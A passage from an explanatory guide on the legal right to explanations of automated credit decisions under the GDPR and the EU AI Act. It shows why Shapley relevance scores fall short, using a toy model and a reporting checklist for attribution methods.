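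Commentators have described the judgment more broadly. The privacy blog datenschutz notizen calls the right to information comprehensive, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) writes that companies must provide detailed information on "the data and formulas". The press release doesn't mention formulas. A company could include a formula alongside a plain explanation, but a formula alone would have the same fault as an algorithm alone. The press release is an unofficial summary, so a company designing its explanations should work from the judgment.

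A list of relevance scores probably falls short of what the press release describes. It may identify the most influential data, but it doesn't explain how the model used them, and it can mislead readers about what would have changed the result. Suppose a contract requires an output of at least 5 from the toy model, f = 2·x1 + 3·x2·x3. The applicant at (1, 2, 0) gets 2 and is refused. Her Shapley values of (2, 0, 0) don't show that she would have passed if x3 alone had been 0.5 or x1 alone had been 2.5. An explanation that combines these facts with a plain description of the procedure comes much closer to the Court's standard.

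Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation when a decision significantly affects them and an organisation based it on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. These include most systems for assessing a person's creditworthiness. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it partly fills gaps left by the GDPR.

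Relevance scores can help identify the main elements of a decision, but they can't explain the system's role in it. The organisation has to say whether the model decided alone or advised a member of staff, what threshold it used, and whether anyone could overrule it. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, made the right to an explanation in Article 86 apply from 2 August 2026. That right covers only high-risk systems, so changes to the timetable for those systems can affect when people can use it. Organisations should check the current consolidated text before relying on the 2026 date.

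### A reporting checklist

Legal notices are short, but the technical report behind them should contain enough detail for another analyst to reproduce the scores. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for this purpose. They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they organise those assumptions around five choices: the value function (what it means for a variable to be missing), the reference, the path between the reference and the case, the distribution of any random changes, and the rule for passing relevance through a network. Few methods involve all five choices.

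The checklist below builds on that idea and also covers the purpose of the scores, their reliability and the limits of what they show. The last column shows the answers for the toy model at (1, 2, 0).

| Item | What to report | Toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What the reader wants to know | Why does this case's output differ from the average? |
| Output scored | The model version, the output and its unit | f = 2·x1 + 3·x2·x3, which equals 2 here; no unit |
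| Reference | The case or group used for comparison | A population of independent standard normal variables, with an average output of 0 |
| Replacement | How missing variables get their values | Random draws from the population; marginal and conditional replacement agree because the variables are independent |
| Estimator and error | The method, its settings and the uncertainty of the scores | Exact Shapley values from all eight coalitions: (2, 0, 0); no sampling error |
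| Stability | Whether other samples, training runs or reasonable references change the result | The formula is fixed, so there is no retraining; with the single reference (0, 0, 1), the scores become (2, 3, −3) |
| Checks passed | The tests of the scores and their results | The scores add up to 2 − 0; setting x1 to 0 lowers the output to 0, while setting x2, x3 or both to 0 leaves it at 2 |
| Claims not made | Conclusions that readers might wrongly draw | The zero for x3 doesn't mean that changing x3 has no effect; the scores don't describe causes outside the model |

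For a trained model, the estimator row should include the software version, the number of samples and the random seed. If the report orders the variables, the stability row should give their possible ranks or tiers. The checks row should include failed tests, since a reader who sees only passed tests can't tell how many the analyst ran.

The entry on claims not made is the easiest to leave out, but the study by Kaur and colleagues suggests why it matters. Even with a tutorial, their participants drew conclusions that the charts didn't support. A warning is more likely to work if it names the specific mistake and appears beside the result than if it is a general disclaimer at the end.

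The sentence "SHAP analysis shows that x1 is the only variable that matters" would be a poor report on the toy model. It omits the reference and the case, and readers will think changing x3 would make no difference.

A good explanation would be: "The output for this case is 2, compared with a population average of 0. Exact Shapley values assign the whole difference to x1. They assign none to x3 because it is at its average, but raising x3 to 0.5 would raise the output to 5."
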